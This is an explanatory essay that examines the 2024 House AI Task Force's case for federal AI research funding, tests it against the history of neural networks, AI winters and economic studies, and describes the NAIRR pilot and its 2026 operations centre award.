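# The House AI Task Force Report of 2024, the History of Federally Funded Research, and the National AI Research Resource

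## What the House report says about AI research funding

The US federal government funds more than half of the research done at American universities. Most of the money is awarded as grants. A professor proposes a project, other scientists judge it, and an agency pays for equipment, salaries and students. Defenders of this system have long pointed to the technologies it produced. In December 2024, the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, a group of members of the House of Representatives, made the same case for AI. It argued that public money built the field, so Congress should keep funding AI research and help researchers get the computers and data they now need. Its report (the House report) covers the history, the economics and the policy request in one chapter, which makes the argument convenient to examine.

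Four terms come up throughout. Basic research aims to understand something, without a particular product in view. The task force mostly used a near-synonym, "fundamental research". Compute is the computing power used to train, run or study AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the federal agency that supports basic research and education in all non-medical fields of science and engineering. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a proposed national pool of computing, data, software and training, open to AI researchers and educators. NSF launched a trial version, the NAIRR pilot, in January 2024.

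### The task force and its report

House leaders of both parties set up the task force on 20 February 2024, with twelve members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, co-chaired it. The members spent most of the year consulting companies, officials, academics and lawyers. On 17 December they published 66 findings and 89 recommendations in fifteen chapters, on subjects including healthcare, farming, energy and intellectual property.

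The report's recommendations are not binding. A task force of this kind can only advise and, unlike a House committee, cannot send a bill to the floor. Its members called the report "certainly not the final word on AI issues for Congress". The timing weakened it further. The Congress that had commissioned the report had about two weeks left, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted on the day of release that Republicans were about to take full control of Congress and the White House.

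The report's focus on global competition and its caution both shape what its research chapter asks for. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) described the report's proposals as focused on the global race for leadership in AI innovation, and research funding appears there largely as a means of staying ahead. A reader who cares more about, say, the safety of AI systems or the price of medicines would need a somewhat different argument for the same grants. The task force also adopted seven guiding principles, one of which was to take an incremental approach, according to *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* by the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computer science departments and computing laboratories. That principle probably explains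 much of the chapter's mild wording.

### The argument, step by step

The case for research money is in the chapter "Research, Development, and Standards". Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Federal money, over decades, produced much of the knowledge behind today's AI and trained many of the people who build it.
2. Industry spends too little on basic research, because it lacks the incentive, and a few large firms now do much of the advanced AI work.
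3. Further progress depends on compute and data that universities mostly lack.
4. Congress should therefore keep funding fundamental AI research, and should support infrastructure that researchers can share.

The task force wrote that the United States has kept its lead in AI "largely due to continued and consistent federal investments in AI R&D". *House AI Task Force Report Underscores Importance of University Research*, from the Association of American Universities (AAU), a group of about seventy leading research universities, highlights this sentence. The word "largely" makes it a stronger causal claim than saying that federal grants helped. It implies that the American lead would have been much smaller with much less federal money, but nobody can observe that alternative history. Venture capital, immigration, a large home market and corporate laboratories could also explain the lead,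 either instead of federal funding or together with it. The task force's argument relies heavily on its main example, the neural network.

A research grant pays for results, which the researchers publish and anyone may use. It also pays for the graduate students who do much of the work and then take what they have learned to a company, a start-up or another university. The task force stressed both benefits and added that university research has been the source of thousands of spin-off companies, with effects on regional economies and jobs. On this account, a project that produces no usable result can still be worth the money because it trained people to do research. The return on a grant is hard to measure partly because it includes this training.

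The task force wrote that government funds AI research "in areas where the industry lacks incentives to invest", and gave national security, public health and weather prediction as examples. This reasoning is standard in economics and goes back to Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. A company that pays for a general discovery bears the whole cost but collects only part of the benefit, because its rivals can use the discovery for free once it is public. The company will therefore spend less than the discovery is worth to society as a whole, and the gap grows as the research gets more general and further from a product.

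The claim that industry neglects basic research is too broad for AI. Large companies have paid for a great deal of basic AI research and have published some of it, including the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But companies choose questions close to their own business, and they can stop publishing whenever secrecy is more profitable.

Concentration of research in a few firms is a separate complaint from underfunding, though the chapter doesn't distinguish them. If three or four firms spent lavishly on basic research, there would be no shortage of money, but those firms would still decide which questions get studied, and outsiders would still struggle to check their results. The imbalance is well documented. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* counted 51 notable AI models from industry in 2023 and 15 from universities.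 The remedy for underfunding is more research money, which could in principle go to anyone, including companies, whereas the remedy for concentration is to give more people outside the big firms the means to do research, even if total spending stays the same.

To train a model, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits a large set of examples. The computing needed is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so a model ten times larger that learns from ten times the data needs about a hundred times the computing. A university group with a few dozen specialised chips can train small models and test ideas on them, but it cannot train a large model and may have trouble even running one. Universities also have less access to data, because companies hold records of their users' behaviour and can pay for licences that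 a university laboratory cannot afford.

How badly this hurts depends on the research. Proving theorems about learning takes almost no compute, while studying how a model's abilities change with scale takes a lot. The premise that progress depends on compute is therefore true of only some AI research, and the strength of the chapter's case for shared infrastructure depends on how much valuable university work needs a lot of compute.

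The conclusion supports both research grants and a shared computing facility, but a reader could accept one without the other. The history is most relevant to the grants, while the case for a shared facility depends much more on the claims about cost and concentration. Someone who accepts all of the history could still prefer ordinary grants, which let each researcher decide whether to spend the money on students or on computer time. Someone who thinks the historical claim is exaggerated could still believe that universities need access to large machines today.

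### The spending figures

The task force gave its argument a financial background with a handful of numbers.

| Amount | Year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $560 million | fiscal 2018 | Federal non-defence spending on AI research |
| $2.1 billion | 2023 | Federal non-defence spending on AI research |
| $2.9 billion | 2023 | Federal spending on AI research |
| $47.4 billion | 2022 | Private investment in AI in the United States |

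Non-defence spending on AI research nearly quadrupled in five years, growing about 30 percent a year. Federal agencies first published this spending as a separate category in 2019, and some of the increase may come from agencies applying the AI label to more projects as it became fashionable. Some of the growth is surely real, but the figures cannot show how much of it was new work. They also combine basic research, applied research and development, whereas the task force's economic argument applies mainly to basic research.

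The private figure is about sixteen times the $2.9 billion, but this ratio doesn't show how much more industry spends on AI research than government does. Private investment is money that investors put into companies. The same $47.4 billion appears in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2023*, which tallied funding for private AI firms. The figure overstates research spending because a start-up may also use the money for salespeople, offices, or computers to serve its customers. It also omits much research spending, because Google, Microsoft and other established companies fund their research mostly from their own revenue, which isn't included in a count of investment deals. The two figures also cover different years.

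A fair comparison would need figures for companies' spending on AI research, and the argument depends on how much of that went to basic research. The $47.4 billion does show that investors had plenty of money for AI in 2022. That is equally compatible with the task force's view that government must pay for what investors neglect and with a sceptic's view that AI hardly needs the government's help.

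### How far the recommendations go

The task force recommended that Congress keep supporting fundamental AI research at universities through agencies such as NSF and the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds much of American physics and runs several of the country's largest research computers. It did not recommend a specific amount. CRA quickly pointed out the omission and contrasted it with a bipartisan group of senators' May 2024 roadmap, which called for at least $32 billion a year.

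The contrast is fair, though CRA and AAU described the senators' $32 billion differently. CRA called it money for non-defence AI research, while AAU called it money for non-defence AI "innovation", starting in fiscal 2026, which can include much besides research. If all of it had gone to research, it would have been roughly fifteen times what was spent on non-defence AI research in 2023. The senators had thus set a target that Congress was unlikely to reach, while the House members had not set one.

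The chapter is even milder on shared computing. The task force recommended that Congress promote infrastructure and data for AI research, and encouraged partnerships in which companies help universities get computing. It also asked Congress to "examine how the NAIRR could provide" such resources. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, described the report more boldly, saying it recommends codifying the NAIRR, or establishing it in law.

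The two versions differ in how much they would require of Congress. Congress could examine the programme by holding a hearing, which would commit nobody to anything. To codify the programme, Congress must pass a statute that creates it and assigns an agency to run it. Such a law often also authorises spending up to a stated level, but no money is available until Congress passes a separate appropriation, which can be much smaller. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law on semiconductors and research, authorised about $15.6 billion for NSF in fiscal 2024, and Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. AAU noted that the senators' roadmap urged Congress to make up some of these shortfalls.

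By this measure, the research chapter stops two stages short of funding for a permanent NAIRR, and Beyer describes it as one stage further along than its wording indicates. Beyer had reason to read it as an endorsement, since he and Obernolte had both sponsored the CREATE AI Act, the 2023 House bill that would establish the NAIRR permanently. One of the bill's sponsors chaired the task force, so it could hardly have overlooked the option of recommending the bill. Its 24 members, drawn from both parties, may have settled on the verb because nobody objected to it.

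The summaries by the research groups support the weaker reading. AAU reported that the task force had emphasised the importance of programmes such as the NAIRR pilot, while CRA mentioned only the general recommendation on infrastructure and data. Both groups represent people who would use the NAIRR, so they would likely have led with a clear recommendation to put it into law, but neither mentioned one. The education proposals that AAU reported are similar in tone: the task force backed NSF's work on AI curricula, called for better science teaching, and proposed that Congress evaluate existing training programmes.

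### How universities and computing researchers received it

*Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses from experts and organisations within three days of the House report's publication. The groups closest to the research chapter liked it, as expected, since their members receive the grants it defends.

AAU focused on the passages about universities and the decades of federal investment. It was also hopeful about the incoming administration because, in Donald Trump's first term, the White House had sought more money for AI research and created new national AI research institutes. AAU saw that record and the two reports from Congress as signs of bipartisan interest in American AI leadership.

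CRA was also pleased with what the House members, like the senators before them, had said about research, but it asked Congress to follow up with legislation.

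## The history of federal research funding as evidence

The task force's research chapter covers history in only a few sentences. It cites federal support for AI since the 1950s, NSF grants behind neural networks and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, the national laboratories, and the companies that grew out of university research. These examples are thin evidence for a claim about seventy years of spending, so testing the claim requires other records.

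The reasoning is older than AI. In November 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American research during the Second World War, how the country should organise science in peacetime. In his July 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Bush argued that new products and medicines draw on a stock of basic knowledge, and that companies left to themselves will add too little to it. He concluded that government should pay for basic research, mostly in universities, and leave scientists free to choose their questions. Congress created NSF in 1950 along roughly these lines. Bush's argument assumed that basic research leads to applied research, which leads to products, a view later writers called the linear model.

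AI fits this tradition only in part. Bush wanted a civilian agency that would support scientists without controlling their work, but most of the early federal money for AI came from the Defense Department, especially the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), founded in 1958. Its managers picked a few laboratories, including those at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and gave them large sums for years at a time. Much of the history behind the task force's case therefore involves military funding, which worked quite differently from the peer-reviewed university grants that the chapter defends.

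### Who paid for neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. It learns when a training procedure adjusts the strength of those connections. In the late 1950s, the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy, supported an early neural network, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. Neural networks then fell out of favour, partly because nobody had a good way to train one with inner layers. When such a network gave a wrong answer, researchers couldn't tell which connections had caused the error.

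The physicist John Hopfield helped revive it. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a memory made of units that are either on or off. Each overall pattern of on and off units has a number that behaves like energy in physics. Units switch one at a time whenever switching lowers the energy, until the network settles. If the stored memories are at the low points, the network will recover a whole memory from a large enough fragment of it.

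Hopfield did the work at the California Institute of Technology and acknowledged partial support from an NSF grant. The grant number begins with the code for NSF's materials research division, so the grant was probably for physics, not AI. Hopfield also listed an affiliation with Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the prize, extended Hopfield's design with the Boltzmann machine. A network that only moves downhill can get stuck in a shallow dip, so a Boltzmann machine sometimes moves uphill by chance. It also has hidden units, which can capture patterns that no pair of visible units could express. Training measures how often two connected units are on together, once while examples hold the visible units fixed and once while the machine runs freely. It changes the strength of their connection in proportion to the difference.

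*A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) acknowledges grants from the System Development Foundation and names no federal agency. The foundation was private, but its wealth was partly public in origin because it came from the sale of the System Development Corporation, a company that had grown by writing software for the Air Force's air defence system.

Nearly all of today's networks learn by a different method, back-propagation, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards to calculate how much each connection contributed. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) popularised this method in work funded by the same foundation and the Office of Naval Research. The Navy's share came from its programmes for personnel and training research.

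NSF has claimed that it supported both laureates' "pioneering work in the 1980s", and the task force relied on that account. The claim holds up well for Hopfield but is less well supported for Hinton. NSF lists an award called "Search Methods for Massively Parallel Networks". COSSA, an association of social science societies, traces the award to an NSF programme for AI and cognitive science in its notice *NSF Researchers Awarded Physics Nobel Prize*. The award's title closely matches the subject of the Boltzmann paper, but Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski did not credit NSF in that paper. The award may have paid for a later stage of the work.

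Hinton then left the United States, moving from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in July 1987 (Hinton, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2024). Press profiles have given a reluctance to take Pentagon money as one reason. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and Canada's natural sciences funding council supported the research in Toronto, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), published on the institute's website. In 2004 CIFAR agreed to start a programme on neural computation, which Hinton led for ten years. Its early members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton.

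CIFAR has an interest in telling this story, but the dates support it. Canadian funding came too late to explain the Boltzmann machine, though it explains more of what followed, because Hinton kept working on neural networks through the 1990s, when the scientific community had lost interest in them, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics*. In 2012, Hinton and two Toronto students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network they had trained on two gaming graphics cards. Google hired all three the following year.

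The task force credited Google's 2017 paper on the transformer. The transformer relies on attention, a mechanism that researchers working with Bengio in Montreal had introduced for translation in 2014. Google's breakthrough therefore built on university research, but much of that research was Canadian.

The neural network example supports public research funding in general better than it supports the claim that American funding produced the American lead. Federal agencies paid for important early steps, and without them the field might have revived later or elsewhere. But because scientists publish their results, American companies could also profit from work that Canada had paid for.

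University computer scientists give a clearer example in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025), a paper that CRA published with NSF support. Several NSF programmes funded the research of Andrew Barto, who shared a Turing Award with Richard Sutton for work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Taufer and colleagues argue that government should fund a broad range of research because nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from. Hopfield's grant is good evidence for that, since an agency choosing only proposals labelled AI in 1981 could easily have missed a physicist interested in memory.

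### The AI winters

The task force described federal investment as "continued and consistent", but money and confidence fell sharply during the periods researchers call AI winters.

By the mid-1960s, US agencies had spent around $20 million on machine translation, largely in the hope of reading Russian documents. They then asked for an outside opinion, and in 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It saw no immediate prospect of a useful system. The committee also recommended support for computational linguistics as a science, but the agencies acted mainly on the negative findings. American funding for machine translation nearly disappeared for more than a decade, an early example of an AI winter.

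ARPA's support for AI shrank in the 1970s. In 1969 Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have a direct connection to a military function, and the agency's managers began to press laboratories for usable results. They ended a five-year programme on speech understanding in 1976, although one of its systems could handle a vocabulary of about a thousand words. In 1983 the agency, by then renamed DARPA, started Strategic Computing, a programme that spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, software and demonstrations such as a self-driving vehicle. Before the programme was half over, a new head of the agency's computing office decided that AI researchers had promised too much and sharply cut their funding.

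"Continued" is a fair description, because some federal agency was nearly always paying for some AI research, but "consistent" is not. In the task force's defence, the variety of agencies partly made up for swings in any one agency's support. When DARPA lost interest, NSF and the Navy could still fund a good idea on a smaller scale. The revival of neural networks in the 1980s drew on a physics grant, a private foundation and a Navy training programme, all outside the main AI budgets of the time.

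The cuts were not clearly mistakes, either. The translation systems of 1966 worked badly, and the statistical methods that eventually replaced them needed far more text and computing power than anyone had at the time. It is hard to say whether steadier funding would have brought those methods forward by a decade or just paid for ten more years of the wrong approach.

### Evidence from more than one case

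The most thorough historical study is *Funding a Revolution*, which a committee of the US National Research Council published in 1999. It examined five areas of computing: relational databases, the internet, theoretical computer science, AI and virtual reality. The committee found that federal agencies had provided roughly 70 percent of the money for university research in computer science and electrical engineering since 1976.

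The database case shows how public and private research can depend on each other. Edgar Codd of IBM proposed the relational database in 1970, but IBM already sold a successful database of an older type and was slow to bring the new one to market. A Berkeley group with NSF and military support built its own version, called Ingres, and the group's code and students went on to several companies. A company had the basic idea and government helped turn it into an industry, which is nearly the reverse of the linear model.

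The weakness of such studies is how their cases were selected. All five areas had already become important when the committee chose them. If federal agencies pay for 70 percent of university computing research, almost any success that drew on university research will have a federal grant in its history, and so will almost any failure. A grant is therefore very weak evidence that federal funding caused the success. The same applies to the thousands of spin-off companies that the task force mentioned.

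We can mostly only guess what would have happened to a single invention without federal money. There is a little evidence for back-propagation, because several people, including Seppo Linnainmaa in Finland and Paul Werbos in the United States, had worked out versions of it in the 1970s, and LeCun published another in France in 1985. If the Navy had turned Rumelhart down, the world would probably still have had back-propagation, perhaps a few years later. The case for public money may be stronger for trained people than for particular ideas, because no one else's work makes up for the loss of a student who never gets a place in a laboratory.

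Economists try to get around the problem with statistics. *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, studies major changes in research appropriations at five federal agencies since the Second World War. A simple correlation between research budgets and growth would mislead, because governments can spend more on research when the economy is doing well. Fieldhouse and Mertens read the historical record behind each change and kept those that seemed unrelated to the current state of the economy, such as changes made because political priorities had shifted. They then tracked innovation and business productivity in the following years.

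More non-defence research led to higher productivity, but only after a long delay. Their first version put the return at 150 to 300 percent, and a later revision lowered this to between 140 and 210 percent. These numbers are easier to interpret with the formula behind them:

return = elasticity × (business output ÷ stock of government research capital)

The elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the research stock grows by one percent. In a hypothetical example, if the elasticity is 0.1 and the stock is worth 5 percent of a year's output, output is 20 times the stock and the return is 0.1 × 20, or 200 percent. An extra dollar in the stock adds about two dollars to output each year. The return is this high partly because the stock is small relative to the economy.

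This estimate is the best quantitative support for the task force's general position, and it is much stronger than the Nobel example. But it is an average across all civilian research, including health, space and energy, with no separate figure for AI. It also depends on Fieldhouse and Mertens's judgement about which budget changes were unrelated to the economy, and effects that take a decade to appear are easy to confuse with those of other events. They found no comparable productivity gain from defence research. Since ARPA and the Navy paid for so much early AI research, the study gives the least support to defence funding, the part of the budget that matters most in AI's history.

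### Kealey's objection

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, has argued since *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) that governments need not fund science. Kealey points out that Britain led the Industrial Revolution with very little state support for research, while France, which spent more, lagged behind. The United States became the world's richest large economy before 1940, when Washington still paid for little research outside agriculture and defence. Kealey also disputes the economic theory, arguing that copying a discovery is expensive because a company needs capable scientists to understand published research. Companies therefore have a reason to do research even when they can't keep it secret. On this view, public research funding mostly displaces private funding.

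Kealey's historical argument is weaker than it looks. Much nineteenth-century technology came from skilled mechanics and needed little formal science, which is hardly true of semiconductors or gene editing. Agriculture was also a large exception, in what was then a farming country. Kealey's claim about displacement is easier to test. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence spending to isolate changes in government research funding across rich countries and French firms. When public funding for an industry's research rose by 10 percent, private funding rose by about 5 percent, whereas it should have fallen if Kealey were right.

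Kealey's argument fits current AI better. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a July 2026 report to President Trump, puts American companies' research and development spending at around $700 billion a year, more than three times the combined spending of government and higher education. Companies' spending on basic research has also grown quickly over two decades and now rivals the federal government's, although companies that fund it this year may not do so next year.

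### From past returns to present budgets

Even if the high estimates of past returns are right, they don't show how much Congress should spend on AI now. Agencies fund what they consider the best proposals first, so the next billion dollars will probably buy less than the last billion did. If the supply of AI researchers is limited and companies are bidding for them, some new money will go to raising salaries. Research also seems to be getting harder. Kratsios cites a study which found that the number of researchers needed to double the density of transistors on a chip had risen more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s. The right sum could still be large, because a return of 200 percent could fall a long way before a project stopped being worthwhile. Fieldhouse and Mertens concluded that government has spent too little on non-defence research, but the history gives little indication of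 how much more it should spend.

Congress and two presidents have since had to choose actual numbers for NSF.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.2 billion (Biden) | about $9.1 billion |
| 2026 | $3.9 billion (Trump) | about $8.8 billion |

Congress did not pass a new research budget for fiscal 2025 and instead extended the previous year's funding level. The Trump administration then proposed cutting NSF's budget by 57 percent for fiscal 2026, but the Republican-controlled Congress rejected nearly all of the cut in January 2026. The final figures do not reflect some of the disruption, because NSF cancelled well over a thousand existing grants in the spring of 2025.

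The White House said that its 2026 request would keep research on AI and quantum information at existing levels. There is no enacted figure to compare with the request, because Congress funds agencies rather than AI as a field. In any case, the history gives little reason to trust that AI can be protected by sparing the AI programmes and cutting most of the rest of NSF. Those cuts would have put at risk the kind of grant that Hopfield had in 1982.

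Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, tells much the same history as the task force. He credits Bush with the foundations of American science and calls the principle of public support for basic research "as sound today as when Bush first articulated" it. He also writes that federally funded science still brings taxpayers a high return. But he draws a different conclusion from this history, arguing that the linear model no longer holds because engineering problems now raise basic questions as often as basic research leads to products. His leading examples are the transistor and the transformer, which both came from corporate laboratories.

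The House members inferred that Congress should keep the system going, but Kratsios infers that it should change who gets the money. He wants agencies to back individual scientists and new kinds of research organisation, with less paperwork and less reliance on the consensus of review panels. McKenzie (2026), a reporter for the American Institute of Physics, summarised his complaint as being that the system is too centred on elite institutions. Some of this fits the neural network history, in which several of the important grants went to people working on an unfashionable idea, but it fits less well with the administration's budgets. Ars Technica's *White House report says Trump can usher in a "new golden age" of science* (2026) found the document surprising from a government that had been proposing "crippling funding cuts to research".

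## Shared research computing and the NAIRR pilot

The history of shared research computing is more relevant to the House members' request for infrastructure that many researchers can use than the history of neural networks, which is mostly about grants to individual researchers. The members' examples of past federal support included the national laboratories, where the Energy Department runs its largest research computers. NSF's supercomputer centres and networks are mainly part of the wider case for the NAIRR.

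### Earlier shared machines

In the early 1980s few American university scientists could use a supercomputer. Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, went to Munich to run simulations on an American-built machine. In 1985 and 1986 NSF set up five supercomputer centres, at Cornell, Illinois, Pittsburgh, Princeton and San Diego. Researchers anywhere in the country could apply for time, and reviewers judged their proposals much as they judged grant applications.

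Distant users also needed a way to reach the machines, so in 1986 NSF linked the centres with a network, NSFNET. Universities joined through regional networks, and by the early 1990s the main links carried about 800 times as much data per second as the first ones. NSF barred purely commercial traffic from these links, which gave companies a reason to build their own. NSF shut the network down in 1995, when commercial providers could take over. At the Illinois centre, Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina wrote Mosaic, the 1993 browser that made the World Wide Web popular.

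The best-known results of a supercomputing programme were therefore a network and a browser, though NSF had bought the supercomputers for neither purpose. This is good evidence that shared facilities can have large unplanned benefits, but weaker evidence that giving AI researchers more computing will lead to better AI research. The selection problem with the computing histories applies here too, since the Princeton centre is much less famous. The maker of its supercomputer closed in 1989, and NSF stopped funding the centre soon afterwards.

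The Energy Department started earlier, with a narrower group of users. In 1974 its predecessor agency opened a computing centre for fusion researchers, which later served the department's other scientists. Since 2003 a programme called INCITE has offered time on the department's machines to outside researchers, including companies. Users who publish their results pay nothing. One of these machines, Summit, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in 2018 with more than 27,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. That year a team used it to train a neural network to find extreme weather in climate simulations. The work earned the team a share of the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

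Most of the NAIRR's parts existed before it was designed. NSF's current programme, ACCESS, succeeded XSEDE in September 2022. It gives researchers and educators at American institutions credits to exchange for time on NSF-funded university computers. Small requests need only a brief description, while a panel reviews the largest. During the pandemic, XSEDE also handled applications to a consortium in which companies and government laboratories donated computing for COVID-19 research.

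### The design of January 2023

Congress ordered a design for the NAIRR in a 2020 law, and NSF and the White House appointed twelve experts from government, universities and private organisations to produce it. Their plan, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), separates running the service from owning the computers. NSF would be the administrative home, which most members supported. It would pay an organisation outside government, the operating entity, to run a website, handle applications and help users. Universities, national laboratories and commercial cloud companies would supply the computing and data, and several federal agencies would pay them.

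The Task Force borrowed this arrangement from synchrotrons, large machines that produce intense X-rays for experiments. One agency maintains the core of a synchrotron, and partners pay for the experimental stations around it. Having a single agency control everything would make responsibility clearer, but the Task Force worried that the agency would neglect researchers whose work lay outside its mission. The drawback of the shared plan is that Congress must fund several agencies for a common purpose, even though different subcommittees write those agencies' budgets.

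| Item | Cost over six years |
|---|---|
| Computing, data and other resources | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $30 million |
| Total | $2.65 billion |

The Task Force put the total at about $2.6 billion. Most of it would fund a new $750 million round of resources every two years. Each round would last six years, so about a third of the equipment would always be fairly new.

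To estimate the cost, the Task Force took one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021 and raised it to allow for unmet demand, which gave about $53 million per thousand users. At that rate, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 users, but the Task Force wanted enough capacity for 150,000 once the system was complete. The plan therefore seems to have relied on computing getting much cheaper.

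The planned capacity at launch was 48 to 60 million hours a year on servers with four GPUs each. That would give 50,000 researchers 1,000 hours each. Alternatively, it could give 25,000 researchers the same amount and let up to 40 teams tackle a problem on the scale of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. With 50 million hours in total, the second option leaves 25 million for the teams:

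25 million server-hours ÷ 40 teams × 4 GPUs = 2.5 million GPU-hours per team

The Task Force also wanted at least one machine able to train a model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

Researchers could get computing time mainly through credits that agencies attached to their grants or by applying to the operating entity. Its staff would decide on small requests, worth about $1,000, within two weeks, and panels would meet every quarter to judge larger ones. Setting this up would take about two years, so the Task Force suggested a pilot on existing machines in the meantime.

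### How the pilot works

Only the pilot started close to this schedule. Congress did not pass a law to create the NAIRR, but in October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot within 90 days. NSF did so in January 2024 and contributed $30 million in fiscal 2024. The Task Force had budgeted $450 million for the first year of the full system.

Suppose a professor at a small college wants to know whether a medical chatbot gives worse advice to patients who write in broken English. The professor can apply to the NAIRR pilot, which is open to researchers and educators at American institutions. The application is a short proposal that explains the study and estimates the computing it needs. The pilot's allocation team arranges a review and, if the proposal passes, assigns the project time on a public machine or a company's service. Support staff then help the professor get started, and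 the pilot's website lists the project with a summary.

The award is computing time or access to a service, usually for a fixed period. It does not cover a student's salary, so it is most useful to people who already have a grant or can do the work themselves. If the study succeeds, the professor publishes it and acknowledges the NAIRR.

NSF and the Energy Department made the first 35 awards in May 2024. Twenty-seven used machines that NSF had funded, and eight used Energy Department systems, including Summit. The department had already planned to retire Summit but extended researchers' time on it to October 2024, partly for the pilot. Oak Ridge shut Summit down on 15 November. The pilot lost its largest public machine almost ten months after it began and a month before the House report came out. NSF still listed time on Summit as a contribution in 2026.

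Most of the other agencies on that list offer data or expertise. For example, NASA and the weather agency NOAA supply datasets, and the standards agency NIST advises on managing risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Energy Department lead NAIRR Secure, the part of the programme for research on sensitive data such as medical records. However, the Task Force had expected agencies to pay for much of the computing as well.

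Companies have filled some of the gap. Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits on its cloud service, and the chip designer NVIDIA pledged $30 million in support, of which $24 million was computing. Together these two pledges exceed what NSF contributed in fiscal 2024. The comparison probably overstates the companies' contribution, because they value their own gifts and spare capacity costs them less than they normally charge for it. Some gifts are limited to particular subjects. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects.

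Pledges are also a poor guide to how much researchers used. Vocareum, which runs online computing classrooms, promised access for 20,000 students, but NSF had counted 6,000 students across the whole programme when it published the list.

### Users and results

The pilot has grown quickly, although the published figures don't all count the same thing.

| Date | Use so far | Partners besides NSF |
|---|---|---|
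| January 2024 | Launch | 10 agencies, 25 private or nonprofit partners |
| May 2024 | 35 projects | |
| December 2024 | More than 100 projects | |
| September 2025 | Over 400 research teams and educators | 14 agencies, 28 private partners |
| 2026, before the September award | Over 600 research projects and 6,000 students | 13 agencies, 28 nongovernmental partners |
| September 2026 | About 900 research teams and educators | Over 25 private partners |

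The September 2025 figures are from NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for proposals to run the permanent service. The figure of 900 is from *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. NSF reported over 800 research projects in its own announcement of the same award. Both numbers can be correct, since an educator who uses the pilot for a class may not have a research project.

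These counts of use show that people want what the pilot offers and that NSF can deliver it. They don't measure how much of the resulting science depended on the pilot. Some of the 900 teams might have found computing elsewhere or done a smaller version of the same study. NSF words its claim carefully, crediting the pilot with enabling work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue".

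The NAIRR Task Force wanted an independent evaluator from the start, with a budget of $5 million a year, and recommended comparing results with what would have happened without the NAIRR. It also told the operating entity to keep data on both declined and successful proposals. An evaluator could then compare applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it. If both groups later did equally good work, the computing would have made little difference.

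The published counts include no such comparison. In its 2025 call, NSF largely left it to the future operator to develop measures of success, and wrote that it "may" separately support an evaluator. It suggested measures such as patents, start-ups and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge the NAIRR. That share would mostly measure how widely researchers use the service, because they would acknowledge it even if they could have done the work without it.

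### The operations centre

Axios (2024) reported that the NAIRR pilot would last two years, which would have ended it in January 2026. The pilot has continued past that date, even though President Trump revoked the order that created it when he returned to office in January 2025. Six months later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended building a "lean and sustainable" operation for the NAIRR, and NSF issued its call for proposals that September.

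On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center, one of NSF's original five supercomputer centres, announced that it had won the award to run the NAIRR Operations Center, worth $35 million over five years. It will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. Both centres have long experience of this work and had people involved in NAIRR's original design. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, and Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, served on the NAIRR Task Force.

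The new centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing and data, build a single website for them and support users. Within a year of the award, it must replace the pilot's website and submit a plan for handling applications. NSF will review its performance after two years.

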